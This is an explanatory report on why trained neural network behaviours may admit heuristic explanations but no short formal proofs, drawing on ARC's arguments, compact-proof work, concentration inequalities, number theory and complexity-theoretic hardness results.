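# Why trained network behaviors may have explanations but no short proofs

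## What counts as a proof about a network, and what counts as an explanation?

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output by doing arithmetic with a large set of fixed numbers called weights. A procedure called training starts with random weights and adjusts them over many rounds until the network does well on a collection of examples. The resulting network often works, but we don't learn from training why it works or when it might fail. To find out, we could try to prove mathematically that the network behaves well, or to explain its behavior in a way that falls short of proof. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, argued in 2024 that proof is out of reach for large networks but that explanation may not be. Whether ARC is right depends a good deal on what "proof" and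 "explanation" mean.

Each layer of a network takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by weights, adds up the products, and usually passes each sum through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The results, called activations, become the next layer's input. After training, the weights stay fixed and only the activations change with the network's input.

A network's performance also depends on its inputs. An input distribution specifies which inputs can occur and how often. Given a distribution and a scoring rule, a network's performance is its average score. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer 0, this average is the network's accuracy.

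### What random testing can establish

The easy way to estimate a network's accuracy is to draw inputs at random from the distribution and count the mistakes. This works very well for ordinary accuracy but badly for rare failures. Suppose the network fails on a fraction p of inputs. The chance that N independent tests all pass is then (1 − p)^N, or roughly e^(−pN), which drops to 5% when pN reaches about 3. So N tests without a failure show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 3/N. After a million clean tests, the rate could still be three in a million, and at that rate a network that handles a billion requests a day would fail 3,000 times daily.

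Ten times as many random tests can detect events only about ten times as rare. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) give the extreme example of distinguishing a probability of 2^−256 from one of 2^−512, which would take about 2^256 random samples. For many circuits, analyzing the structure can distinguish the two with exponentially less work. They also object that sampling measures a probability without showing why it has that value.

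### A program and a general argument

A proof about a network guarantees a level of performance instead of estimating it from a sample. This report uses the definition in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024), where a proof establishes that a particular network's average score is at least some number b. The proof consists of a program, C, that computes a number from the network's weights, and a mathematical argument, Q, that for every network of the given design, whatever its weights, this number is no higher than the network's true average score. If Q is correct, the number C returns for a particular network is a proven lower bound on that network's average score.

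A single unit with 100 inputs is enough to show how this works. Each input is +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of the others, and each weight is 0.1 or −0.1. The unit adds 3 to the weighted sum, and its output counts as correct when it is positive. The unit is correct on about 99.8% of inputs.

- A program that tries all 2^100 inputs would return exactly that figure, after some 10^30 runs.
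- A much shorter program adds up the sizes of the weights, which gives 10, and checks whether the constant 3 exceeds that. If it did, no input could make the output negative, and the program could return 100%. It does not, so the program has to return 0%.
- A third program, just as short, adds up the squares of the weights instead and applies Hoeffding's inequality, a standard theorem about sums of independent terms. It returns 98.9%.

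All three are valid proofs, but they differ in how much computation they take and how much they establish. Gross and colleagues measure both. They measure proof length by counting the arithmetic operations needed to run C, and they also track how that number grows with the size of the network and its inputs. They leave out the length of the argument Q because it is a few pages of mathematics that someone writes once for all networks of that design, and any reasonable Q is far shorter than the list of weights alone. They also leave out the months that a researcher might spend discovering a good C. Bound tightness is the proved figure divided by the true one, so it is about 0.99 for the third program and 0 for the second.

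Two extreme proofs exist for every network with finitely many inputs. The brute-force proof runs the network on every input and has a tightness of exactly 1. It is too long for most purposes, since even a 28 by 28 image of black or white pixels can take about 10^236 forms. At the other extreme, a program that ignores the weights and returns 0% as a lower bound on accuracy takes almost no computation and is always correct, because accuracy can't be negative. Compact proofs lie between these extremes. They take much less computation to check than brute force and still establish something worth knowing.

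The third program did better than the second with the same amount of computation because it used the independence of the inputs, which the input distribution guarantees. That guarantee does not extend to deeper layers. The units of the second layer all draw on the same inputs, so their activations depend on one another in ways that the weights determine, and anyone who wants to use independence there has to prove it first.

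### Estimates that stay open to revision

A heuristic explanation does not require a proof. *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, a 2024 essay from the Alignment Research Center, defines it as a best guess based on the structure people have pointed out so far, assuming by default that there is no more.

The essay's example is the share of pi's decimal digits that are zeros. Nobody knows a reason why pi should favor one digit over another, so it is natural to treat the digits as random and estimate one in ten. This estimate comes from reasoning rather than measurement, though one can check it against the digits. Samora (2026) describes in *The Afterlife of Pi* how William Shanks, an English schoolmaster, published 607 decimals in 1853. Random digits would give about 61 of each, give or take 7 or so. Shanks's figures contain 58 zeros, as one would expect, but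 only 44 sevens, and the mathematician Augustus De Morgan wondered whether the shortage was a property of pi or ordinary fluctuation. (Shanks's figures are wrong from the 528th decimal on.) Counting cannot settle the question for all the digits. As of December 2026, no one has proved that a tenth of them are zeros, or even that infinitely many are.

Christiano and colleagues call the default behind such guesses the presumption of independence. When two quantities have no known relation, the rule is to estimate the average of their product as the product of their averages. For two events, it is to multiply their probabilities. The rule is old, and they credit the mathematician Terence Tao with stating it in nearly this form. They wanted to formalize it as a heuristic estimator, which would do for such arguments what a proof checker does for proofs. A proof checker returns "proved", "disproved"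 or "don't know", and one valid proof settles the question. A heuristic estimator would always return a number, even with no arguments, and would consider all the arguments it was given together, since each might undercut another.

Prime numbers show how badly such a guess can go wrong. A whole number near N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If "x is prime" and "x + 1 is prime" were unrelated, there would be about N/(ln N)² neighboring pairs of primes up to N, and infinitely many in all. In fact the only such pair is 2 and 3, because one of any two neighbors is even. The presumption gives the same estimate for twin primes, x and x + 2, but in that case the known corrections raise it by only about 30%, and the result agrees with the counts. Christiano and colleagues distinguish two kinds of doubt about such estimates. The probabilities in the estimate account for chance, such as an unusually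 empty stretch of numbers, but not for the possibility that someone will notice a relation nobody had thought of. An estimate made with a stated probability of 1 could therefore still be false. They call this second weakness defeasibility.

Christiano and colleagues listed six properties that a sound estimator should have, but they knew of no estimator with all six, and there was still no general definition when they wrote. Later work produced usable methods for particular kinds of network, including the one in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026).

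### An explanation that nobody may be able to read

In ordinary speech, an explanation is something a person can follow. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what algorithm a network runs from its weights and activations, and much of their work aims at explanations of this kind. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe the field as a search for causal explanations that are implicit in the network and that researchers can extract.

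The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* says that finding an explanation humans can understand is probably much harder than finding any explanation at all, and concedes that no one has shown that explanations can be found efficiently. ARC's *Competing with sampling* goes further and says that the explanation could be as large and unreadable as the network itself, so long as an algorithm can turn it into an estimate. ARC's *AlgZoo* uses an almost entirely numerical definition, in which an explanation of a trained network amounts to an estimate of its loss (the error score that training reduces) derived from the network's internal workings rather than from samples.

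A proof and an explanation of this kind are both computations on the weights that end in a number, but only the proof's number comes with a guarantee.

Explanations that come without a guarantee have to be judged some other way. ARC proposes to count surprise in bits, where one bit is the surprise of a coin landing the way someone called it. The total is the number of arbitrary-looking choices in the explanation plus the surprise that remains once one accepts it. The essay's example is a small logic circuit with eight true-or-false inputs that outputs "true" in all 256 cases. With no explanation, the surprise is 256 bits. One explanation is that the last gate is an OR, which is true three times in four when its inputs are random. This takes one bit to state and brings the total down to about 107. A better explanation is that one half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other. This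 takes 23 bits and leaves no surprise, since "A or not A" is always true. The two parts of the total correspond to proof length and bound tightness, but both are measured in bits. The best explanation of this circuit happens to be a proof. For a cryptographic hash function, a program designed to scramble its input, ARC would not expect anyone to do better than treat the output as random.

### The argument of 2024

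ARC had helped to fund the work by Gross and colleagues, who tried out proofs of many lengths on a small transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) and found that the shorter ones proved less. ARC took this as a sign of a general difficulty. Its argument has three premises:

1. Whoever proves something about a network must account for every way in which its parts could interact, including interactions that are incidental to the behavior in question. Each of these adds an error term, and the proof needs a worst-case bound on it, that is, a limit that holds however the terms combine.
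2. The way to avoid the worst case is to prove that the incidental terms have no structure that would make them add up. Proving a lack of structure is hard.
3. Whoever gives a heuristic explanation may assume a lack of structure by default and revise the estimate if someone finds structure.

ARC concludes that proof is too strict a standard for large networks. It illustrates this with an image-recognition network in which one unit responds to curves and feeds a later unit that does the same. An interpretability researcher who sees strong weights between the two will say that the first drives the second. To prove it, the researcher would also have to rule out any "anti-curve" unit elsewhere that cancels the signal. Nobody has pointed to one, and in practice people assume there is none.

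The first premise is mathematical and follows from the definition of a proof. Q has to hold for every set of weights, so C can rely only on what it has computed, and anything it leaves out could be as harmful as the network's design permits. Gross and colleagues describe a proof as setting the unexplained parts of the network to whatever values reduce performance most.

The second premise is also about mathematics, but the support for it is a track record. ARC cites pi, the scrambling of hash functions, the spread of a gas through a room, and the Collatz conjecture, which says that if one keeps halving even numbers, and tripling odd ones and adding one, every starting number eventually leads to 1. AI systems have been settling old problems quickly in 2026, so the track record could go out of date, but these examples have held so far. The October edition of ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems*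 (2026) still includes the Collatz conjecture, along with Émile Borel's conjecture that irrational algebraic numbers such as the square root of 2 have evenly distributed digits. The twin prime conjecture is also open. The statistician Weijie Su used an OpenAI model to prove that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within 186 of each other, improving on a bound of 246 that had stood for twelve years. But he told Han (2026), in *孪生素数间隙刷新至186！苏炜杰独家解读*, that the twin prime conjecture itself remained far off.

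Even a perfect track record would show only that such proofs are hard to find. Proof length measures the work of checking a proof that someone already has, so a short proof about pi or about a network may exist that nobody has thought of. Networks also differ from pi in that a network with finitely many inputs always has a brute-force proof, while pi's digits never end, so no brute-force check can settle a claim about all of them. For networks, the only question is how much shorter than brute force a proof can be. Showing that no short proof exists takes an argument from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require.

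The third premise is a rule of method, so one can adopt or decline it but not refute it. One can, however, test whether estimates made under the rule are close to the truth. That depends on an empirical assumption that the three premises leave unstated, that a large trained network contains many incidental terms which mostly behave as if they were unrelated. Unlike the digits of pi, a network's weights are the result of a search. Training adjusts billions of them at once to lower the loss, and this could in principle leave relations among the small terms that no one has noticed.

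## Why do many small errors usually cancel?

The appeal of treating leftover terms as unrelated is that it makes their estimated total much smaller. Suppose a quantity is the sum of n small errors, each of size e and each as likely to be positive as negative. If they all have the same sign, they add up to n times e. Usually the signs are mixed and most of the total cancels. Squaring the sum shows how much remains. The square consists of n squared errors, which average e² each, and n(n − 1) products of two different errors. If the errors are independent, such a product is positive as often as negative and averages zero, so only the squares count:

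average of (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ)² = n × e²

This average is the variance of the sum, and its square root, e√n, is the sum's typical size. This slower growth is called square-root cancellation. For 10,000 errors of size 0.01, the typical sum is about 1 and the worst case is 100. For a million such errors, the figures are 10 and 10,000. The worst case is √n times the typical case, so the gap widens as terms are added.

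Even weak correlations among the errors can undo much of this cancellation. Suppose every pair of the 10,000 errors has a correlation of 0.01, which is too weak to notice in any one pair. The variance of the sum includes a product for each of about 100 million ordered pairs. Together these products add 100 to the variance, so the typical sum rises from 1 to about 10.

### How rare a large sum is

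The variance alone gives only a weak limit on rare events. It guarantees that a sum exceeds ten times its typical size at most 1% of the time. Wassily Hoeffding proved a far stronger limit in 1963. If n independent terms each average zero, and none is larger than a in size, then

P(|x₁ + … + xₙ| > t) ≤ 2 exp(−t² / (2na²))

For the 10,000 errors, na² is 1. The chance of a total beyond 5 is therefore below one in 100,000, and the chance of a total beyond 10 is at most about 4 in 10^22. (The 98.9% that the third program proved for the single unit with 100 inputs comes from the one-sided version of this inequality, with t = 3.)

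The MIT lecture notes *Concentration Inequalities, Scalar and Matrix Versions* give the proof, which is short:

1. Replace the sum S by e^(λS) for some positive number λ. This quantity becomes enormous when S is large. A positive quantity can exceed K times its average at most 1/K of the time, so the chance that S exceeds t is at most the average of e^(λS) divided by e^(λt).
2. Write e^(λS) as the product of the n factors e^(λxᵢ). Because the terms are independent, the average of this product equals the product of the averages.
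3. Show by calculus that each of those averages is at most e^(λ²a²/2).
4. Choose the λ that makes the limit smallest, which is t/(na²), and double the result to cover large negative sums.

Only step 2 uses independence. Christiano and colleagues adopt the rule used in that step as a default guess, but it is a premise of Hoeffding's theorem.

Hoeffding's inequality needs all the terms to be jointly independent, which is a stronger premise than the variance calculation's requirement that each pair be unrelated. Suppose someone tosses 13 coins, scores heads as +1 and tails as −1, and multiplies together the scores in every possible group of one or more coins. This gives 8,191 products, each +1 or −1, and any two of them are independent. Judged by its variance, their sum should typically be about 90 in size, but it is −1 unless all 13 coins land heads. In that case, which happens once in 8,192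 times, every product is +1 and the sum is 8,191. Checking every pair of products would reveal no relation, and repeating the 13 tosses a few hundred times would probably never produce the large sum.

A trained network's weights are fixed, not random, so Hoeffding's inequality becomes a statement about counting. Of all the ways to assign signs to 10,000 errors of size 0.01, fewer than one in 100,000 give a total larger than 5 in magnitude. A heuristic explanation can assume that the signs in a particular network are not among those exceptions, but a proof has to show it.

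### When there are too many sums to add up

Proving that the errors in a single sum cancel is easy. A program can add up the 10,000 numbers and get the exact total, which is a short proof that assumes nothing about independence. So small errors are not hard to handle in a proof just because there are many of them.

A network has a different sum of errors for every input, because each input produces different activations for the weights to multiply. A network that reads 20 words from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10^94 possible inputs. A brute-force proof would add up the errors for each one. A compact proof has to cover huge numbers of inputs with one bound, usually based on the most that each layer can stretch any vector.

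Because of cancellation, a vector can pass through four large random matrices with little change in length. Suppose each matrix has 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns, and its entries are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 1/1,024, so a typical entry is about 1/32 in size. The input is a vector of length 1 whose 1,024 coordinates are also about 1/32 each. Every coordinate of the first matrix's output is then a sum of 1,024 products, each about 1/1,024 in size and random in sign. With square-root cancellation, this sum is about 32/1,024, or 1/32, so the output also has a length of about 1. A bound in the *Concentration Inequalities, Scalar and Matrix Versions* notes implies that a single matrix has less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of lengthening a given vector by more than 11%. After all four matrices, the length is still about 1, give or take 4%.

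Now suppose that nobody may assume cancellation. If the signs in one row happened to match those of the input, that row's sum would be about 1 instead of 1/32, and if all 1,024 rows matched, the output would have length 32. The Frobenius norm allows for exactly this, and for these matrices it is 32. The spectral norm is a better guide, because it is the largest stretch that the matrix can really produce. For a large random matrix of this kind it is close to 2. (The notes prove the corresponding bound for symmetric matrices, and the figure is the same without symmetry.)

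| Length of the vector after four matrices | Figure |
|---|---|
| Typical vector | about 1 |
| Worst vector, found by multiplying the four matrices together | about 3.5 |
| Bound from multiplying the four spectral norms | about 16 |
| Bound from multiplying the four Frobenius norms | about 1,000,000 |

The product of the spectral norms overshoots because it is accurate only if each matrix's output points in the direction that the next matrix stretches most, and unrelated matrices don't tend to line up that way. The Frobenius norms overshoot by a factor of about 32 at each layer relative to the typical vector, and these factors multiply. They are quick to compute, though, since each takes only about a million squarings.

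Multiplying two of these matrices takes about a billion multiplications by the ordinary method, which is practical. Jason Gross, the first author of the compact-proofs paper, agreed with this in an interview with Filan, *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, and said the main difficulty comes from the non-linear functions between the layers. A function that replaces negative numbers with zero switches off different units depending on the input. A layer of 1,024 units has up to 2^1,024 on-off patterns, and each leaves a different set of terms to add up, so no single product of matrices describes what happens to all inputs. The product of the norms is still a valid bound, because replacing negative numbers with zero never makes a vector longer. But it is as loose as before, and the easiest way to tighten it was to multiply the matrices out, which a prover can no longer do. Random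 matrices are only a model here, though Gross and colleagues found similarly loose norm bounds in a trained transformer.

### Directions that barely overlap

The same problem arises with pairs of features. A feature is a property of the input, such as being written in French, that a network represents as a direction in the space of its activations. A network can have many more features than that space has dimensions, provided the directions are nearly at right angles. The overlap between two vectors of length 1 is their dot product, the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For two random directions in 1,024 dimensions, the dot product has 1,024 terms, each about 1/1,024 in size. Their signs are mixed, so they mostly cancel, and the overlap is typically about 1/32, or 0.03.

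Suppose there are 50,000 features and 100 of them are active at once. A later unit that reads one of them, with a signal of 1, also picks up a little of the other 99. If these contributions are unrelated, they add up to about 0.3, which is tolerable. A prover who has not examined the overlaps must allow for total interference of 99. Checking every pair would show that the largest overlap among 50,000 random directions is about 0.2, which lowers the bound to about 20. Even using the full list of overlaps, the prover could not get below about 10, because some set of 99 features does interfere that much. Inputs that activate exactly those features together may never occur, but the prover would have to prove that too.

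Checking every pair also takes a lot of computation. The roughly 1.25 billion pairs need 1,024 multiplications each, or about 1.3 trillion in total. Another method calculates the sum of the squares of all the overlaps with about a fiftieth of the work. This proves that the overlaps are small on average, but it doesn't rule out that a few pairs of features point in almost the same direction.

Gross told Filan that finding a way to bound the overlaps of random vectors much faster than checking every pair would mean solving open problems in theoretical computer science. The alternative, he said, is to choose the vectors systematically instead of at random. For example, a family of vectors based on the Kerdock code, from coding theory, contains 525,312 directions in 1,024 dimensions, no two of which overlap by more than 1/32. That is ten times as many directions as in the random example, and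 their largest overlap is much smaller. The bound follows from the formula that generates the vectors, so nobody has to compare any pairs.

### A cancellation that mathematicians could prove

Number theory has a famous case of cancellation across infinitely many sums. The Möbius function, μ(n), is 0 if n is divisible by the square of a prime. Otherwise it is +1 if n has an even number of prime factors and −1 if n has an odd number. For example, μ(6) is 1, μ(30) is −1 and μ(12) is 0. The Mertens function, M(x), is the sum of μ(n) for every whole number n from 1 to x.

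If every term had the same sign and none were zero, M(1,000,000) would be a million in size. If the signs were unrelated, the total would be on the order of the square root of a million, or 1,000. MathWorld's *Mertens Function* lists the true value as 212. Here too, a computer can quickly check a single sum by adding up its million terms, but adding up terms can't prove a statement about M(x) for every x.

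The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to such a statement. It dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + …, which mathematicians extend to complex numbers s. Apart from some well-understood exceptions, the hypothesis places all the zeros of this function where the real part of s is exactly 1/2. *Picking up the partial sums of the Möbius function problem* (2026) gives the formula that connects the zeros to M(x) when the real part of s is above 1:

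1/ζ(s) = (1 − 1/2^s)(1 − 1/3^s)(1 − 1/5^s)… = s ∫₁^∞ M(x)/x^(s+1) dx

Multiplying out the product over primes gives a term μ(n)/n^s for each n. If |M(x)| never exceeds some constant times x^θ, the integral is finite whenever the real part of s is above θ, so 1/ζ(s) is finite there and ζ(s) cannot be zero. Kim and Nguyen (2025) explain in *On counterexamples to the Mertens conjecture* that the Riemann hypothesis follows if θ can be as close to 1/2 as one likes. The converse also holds, so the hypothesis is equivalent to square-root cancellation in M(x), apart from factors that grow more slowly than any power of x.

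People believed this long before anyone could prove it, partly because of the presumption of independence. Such beliefs are common in number theory. Christiano and colleagues looked at a random sample from Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems in the field and guessed that they could find a convincing argument based on this presumption for more than three-quarters of the problems, though they warned against taking the figure too seriously.

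The presumption also pointed to the right answer where extensive computation suggested the wrong one. In 1897 Franz Mertens conjectured that M(x) never exceeds √x in size, but Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele disproved this in 1985. The first exception lies below e raised to the power 1.96 × 10^19. According to *A round of Pintz to celebrate oscillations in sums* (2025), computations have confirmed that M(x) stays below 0.571√x in size for every x from 2 up to 10^16. Anyone who modelled the signs as coin tosses would still have expected an exception, because a running total of coin tosses eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of the square root.

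The signs are not actually coin tosses. For instance, doubling an odd number always reverses its sign, because it adds one prime factor. The presumption leaves out a vast number of such relations and still gets the main behavior right.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day, the maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct after running several independent checkers (Lean and Mathlib communities, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

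The proof's central step is an upper bound on a weighted sum over prime powers, according to Rubinstein (2026) in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. The proof does not add up Möbius values. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes how the rest follows. Number theory supplies the bound over long ranges of x, and analysis shows that a zero to the right of 1/2 would violate that bound. A symmetry of the zeta function pairs zeros on one side of 1/2 with zeros on the other, which rules out the left side too.

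Although the hypothesis took 167 years to prove, a proof of it can be checked in hours. Five days after the first version, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a proof of about 76,000 lines, less than 1/200 the length of the first. Rubinstein reports that six checkers accepted it in a five-hour run.

It is less clear that anything similar could work for a network. The Alignment Research Center's second premise is that proving a lack of structure is hard, and the Riemann hypothesis was proved by using a great deal of structure in the primes, not by showing that they lack it. The Möbius function has a one-line definition that applies to every whole number, and the product over the primes and the symmetry of the zeta function follow from it. This lets a finite argument settle infinitely many sums. The small terms left over in a network's weights may have no such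 definition. A matrix of them is a list of a million numbers, and a proof about it may have nothing to use except the numbers themselves. Training did produce them by a rule, and experiments would have to test whether that rule leaves them looking independent. But the rule is a long computation on a large body of data, and a prover would need to extract from it something as useful as the product over the primes.

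## Is it known that short proofs do not exist?

For the networks that people actually train, nobody has shown that short proofs don't exist. People tend to run four claims together here, and the evidence for them is uneven:

- **Nobody has a short proof.** This is true of today's large language models, but it only describes what researchers have managed so far.
- **No efficient method can find one.** For some random problems that resemble the leftover noise in a network there is good evidence, though it rests on unproved conjectures.
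- **Some specially built networks have none.** This follows from NP ≠ coNP, a conjecture that most complexity theorists believe.
- **A typical trained network has none.** Complexity theory offers no real evidence about this, for or against.

A proof that nobody can find is of little use to someone who wants a guarantee. So ARC could be right in practice that proof is too strict a standard, even if short proofs exist.

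In complexity theory, a proof is short if the work of checking it grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as n² or n³, while the work of brute force grows exponentially. These growth rates describe what happens as networks get larger, so they can't establish whether a short proof exists for any single network.

### Networks that encode puzzles

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues showed that it is NP-complete to decide whether some input makes a network violate a given property. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions whose "yes" answers all have short proofs. An efficient method for an NP-complete problem would give efficient methods for every other problem in NP. The result covers ReLU networks, whose units replace negative sums with zero.

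The idea is to build a network that checks solutions to a puzzle. In the puzzle called 3-SAT, one has to set a list of variables to true or false so that every clause on another list holds. Each clause joins three variables or their negations, as in "a or b or not c". A simplified version of the construction goes as follows:

1. Give the network one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false.
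2. For the clause "a or b or not c", add a unit that computes c − a − b and replaces negative results with zero. If the inputs are all 0 or 1, this unit gives 1 when the clause fails and 0 when it holds.
3. For each input x, use two more units to compute ½ − |x − ½|, which is zero only if x is exactly 0 or 1.
4. Add everything up.

The output is zero exactly when the inputs encode a solution, so it is always above zero exactly when the puzzle has no solution. The network for a puzzle with 1,000 variables and 5,000 clauses needs about 7,000 units.

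In 2021, Marco Sälzer and Martin Lange repaired flaws in the original proof and showed that the problem is NP-complete even for networks with a single layer of such units. A violating input may have infinitely many decimal places, which would make it impossible to write out, but a proof can list which units are switched on instead. The remaining problem is a set of linear inequalities, which a computer can solve efficiently.

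One bad input is enough to show that a network is unsafe, but a proof of safety has to cover every input. For the network above, such a proof would also show that the puzzle has no solution. If every safe network had a short proof of safety, every unsolvable puzzle would therefore have a short proof that it is unsolvable. NP would then equal coNP, the class of questions for which every "no" has a short proof. Most complexity theorists think the two classes differ, but no one has proved it.

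If they are right, every method of proof leaves some safe networks without a short proof of safety. But those could all be networks that someone built around a hard puzzle. Engineers routinely solve puzzles like 3-SAT with millions of variables, because the ones in chip design are much easier than the worst case. Trained networks may also be easier to prove safe than the worst case.

The result is also about guarantees for every input. A short computation always exists for estimating average accuracy to within a percentage point. Consider all networks of one design with a million weights of 16 bits each. Call a list of test inputs good if every one of these networks has an accuracy on the list within one point of its true accuracy. By Hoeffding's inequality, a random list of 60 billion inputs is almost certain to be good. A program could run any of these networks on a good list, subtract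 one point and return a correct lower bound, with far less computation than brute force. But the argument Q would still be missing, because nobody knows a practical way to prove that a particular list is good, even though most are. A bound that is off by a point would also be too loose to rule out failures that occur once in a million inputs.

Other networks have short proofs that only some people can find. Suppose someone multiplies two secret primes of about 300 digits each and publishes the product, which ends in 9. They build a network that raises an alarm if its input is one of the two primes and ends in 7. If both primes end in 3, the alarm can never sound, and anyone who knows the primes can prove this quickly. Nobody else has a practical way to find that proof, since as far as they can tell, both primes might end in 7.

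According to the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, most cryptographers believe one can scramble any program, including a network, so that no efficient observer learns more from the code than from the program's inputs and outputs. Whoever did the scrambling could still prove things about the result by revealing the original program and the random numbers used. ARC therefore wants to watch networks during training instead of only analyzing the finished weights.

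### Sums that are hard to bound

Random problems are closer to ARC's argument, since the terms that a prover must bound in a trained network look more like noise than like a hidden puzzle. Bandeira, Kunisky and Wein (2019), in *Computational Hardness of Certifying Bounds on Constrained PCA Problems*, studied one that resembles the sums of errors in a network. It starts with a symmetric matrix W whose entries are random, with mean zero and variance 1/n (2/n on the diagonal). The vector x has n coordinates, each either +1/√n or −1/√n. The task is to bound the largest possible value of

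xᵀWx = the sum of Wᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ over all i and j

One can think of x as a list of yes-or-no features of an input, and Wᵢⱼ as a leftover interaction between features i and j. For n = 1,024, the sum has about a million terms.

| Value of the sum | Approximate figure for n = 1,024 |
|---|---|
| Typical size for a random x | 0.04 |
| Largest value for any x | 1.5 |
| Bound from the largest eigenvalue of W | 2 |
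| Bound from adding up the sizes of all terms | 25 |

As n grows, the true maximum approaches 1.5264 and the eigenvalue bound approaches 2. An efficient algorithm can find an x that comes as close to the maximum as one likes, assuming a widely believed conjecture from physics. Certifying that no x does better is another matter. A certificate, like the program C in a proof about a network, has to return a valid bound for every matrix, however unlikely. Bandeira and colleagues argue that no efficient program can certify anything below 2:

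1. Suppose that an efficient program could certify a bound of 1.9 for nearly all random matrices.
2. Take a random matrix and rotate its leading eigenvectors so that they line up with a hidden vector of the allowed form. The eigenvalues stay the same, but the hidden vector now gives a sum of, say, 1.95.
3. The program must return at least 1.95 for these doctored matrices, and it returns at most 1.9 for ordinary ones. So it can tell them apart.
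4. If no efficient program can tell them apart, no such certificate exists.

To support the last step, they proved that low-degree polynomials can't solve a closely related detection problem. A polynomial of degree D can only detect patterns that involve at most D entries of the data at a time. Counting the triangles in a graph, for example, takes degree 3. They relied on the low-degree conjecture, which holds that if such polynomials fail on a sufficiently symmetric problem with some noise, all efficient algorithms fail.

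In its general form, that conjecture is false. *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Buhai, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025) refuted a version that covers slower algorithms, using a counterexample that takes about n^(log n) steps to detect. Mao then disproved the polynomial-time version, with the help of OpenAI's models, in *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (2026). Mao constructed random graphs in which any group of edges up to a certain size, which can be on the order of (log n)², looks exactly like a series of coin tosses. Yet a program can recognize the graphs in about n² steps, even after a small fixed fraction of the edges are replaced at random. The program multiplies entries from part of the graph's table of connections, arranges the products in a matrix and computes the matrix's rank, which is the number of columns that don't depend on the others. The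 graphs follow a hidden algebraic rule that keeps this rank low.

This is a much more complicated example of the same kind as the 13 coin tosses, whose products are independent in pairs but not all together. Someone who examined only small groups of edges and assumed there was nothing else to find would conclude that Mao's graphs were random.

Neither counterexample gives a better certificate for random matrices. The theorem about low-degree polynomials also still holds, and Buhai and colleagues think that such results can still count as evidence of hardness. But the evidence that proofs are hard to find for the matrix problem now depends on judging that the problem has no hidden algebraic structure of the kind Mao used. Mao leaves open which natural assumptions would rule out such structure.

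Even if the judgment is right, it applies only to programs that start from the matrix alone. The argument does not rule out that a checker given a helpful hint could certify a smaller bound. The bound of 2 is also only 31% above the true maximum. The table shows a much larger gap between the maximum and the typical sum of 0.04. No proof about all x can close that gap, because some x reaches 1.5. A prover would have to show that the network's inputs rarely produce such an x.

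### Short refutations that are hard to find

Random 3-SAT puzzles show more clearly that a short proof can exist and still be hard to find. A random puzzle with n variables and many more clauses than variables almost certainly has no solution. The best assignment satisfies only slightly more than 7/8 of the clauses, which is about what a random assignment achieves. Proving that a given puzzle has no solution, called refuting it, is much harder.

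Some of the lower bounds here rule out short proofs without relying on an unproved conjecture, but each covers only one style of proof. Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi proved in 1988 that when the number of clauses is a large enough fixed multiple of n, almost every random puzzle has only exponentially long refutations in resolution, a system whose single rule combines "A or x" and "B or not x" into "A or B". Similar limits hold for sum-of-squares proofs, which establish an inequality by writing the difference between its two sides as a sum of squares. Bandeira and colleagues take these limits to suggest that efficient refutation is hard unless the number of clauses is well above n^1.5.

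A different style can do better. In 2006 Uriel Feige, Jeong Han Kim and Eran Ofek showed that short refutations almost always exist once the number of clauses exceeds a constant times n^1.4, although they knew no efficient way to find them below about n^1.5. For a million variables, and ignoring constants, this is the range from about 250 million clauses to a billion. Their refutation combines three facts:

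- Any assignment makes about half of the entries in the clauses true, or 1.5 per clause on average. One can check this by counting how often each variable appears with and without "not".
- An eigenvalue bound shows that no assignment can give much more than three quarters of the clauses a mixture of true and false entries. An assignment that satisfied every clause would therefore have to make all three entries true in at least about a quarter of them. To keep the average at 1.5, nearly all the other clauses would have exactly one true entry. So nearly every clause would have an odd number of true entries.
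- "An odd number of these three entries is true" is a simple equation, and some small groups of these equations contradict each other. The refutation lists many such groups with little overlap. At least one clause in each group must break the odd-number rule, which adds up to more exceptions than "nearly every clause" allows.

The list is easy to check once someone has found the groups, which is the hard part. A researcher who had tried only resolution or only efficient search might well have concluded that these puzzles had no short refutations. Researchers could make the same mistake with networks. However, the method does not work on sparser puzzles, such as those with ten clauses per variable.

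### Does every outrageous coincidence have an explanation?

The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) case against proof also depends on there being an alternative. In 2023 ARC conjectured that short explanations exist even where short proofs may not. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* presents this conjecture as a formal version of the mathematician Timothy Gowers's idea that when something in mathematics looks like an outrageous coincidence, there is a reason for it.

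The conjecture is about reversible circuits. These turn a string of 3n bits into another string of 3n bits in such a way that the output determines the input. Call a circuit exceptional if no input that ends in n zeros gives an output that ends in n zeros. According to the conjecture, there is an efficient checking program V that reads a circuit and a piece of advice, with two properties:

- For every exceptional circuit, there is some advice of polynomial length that makes V accept.
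- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice makes V accept.

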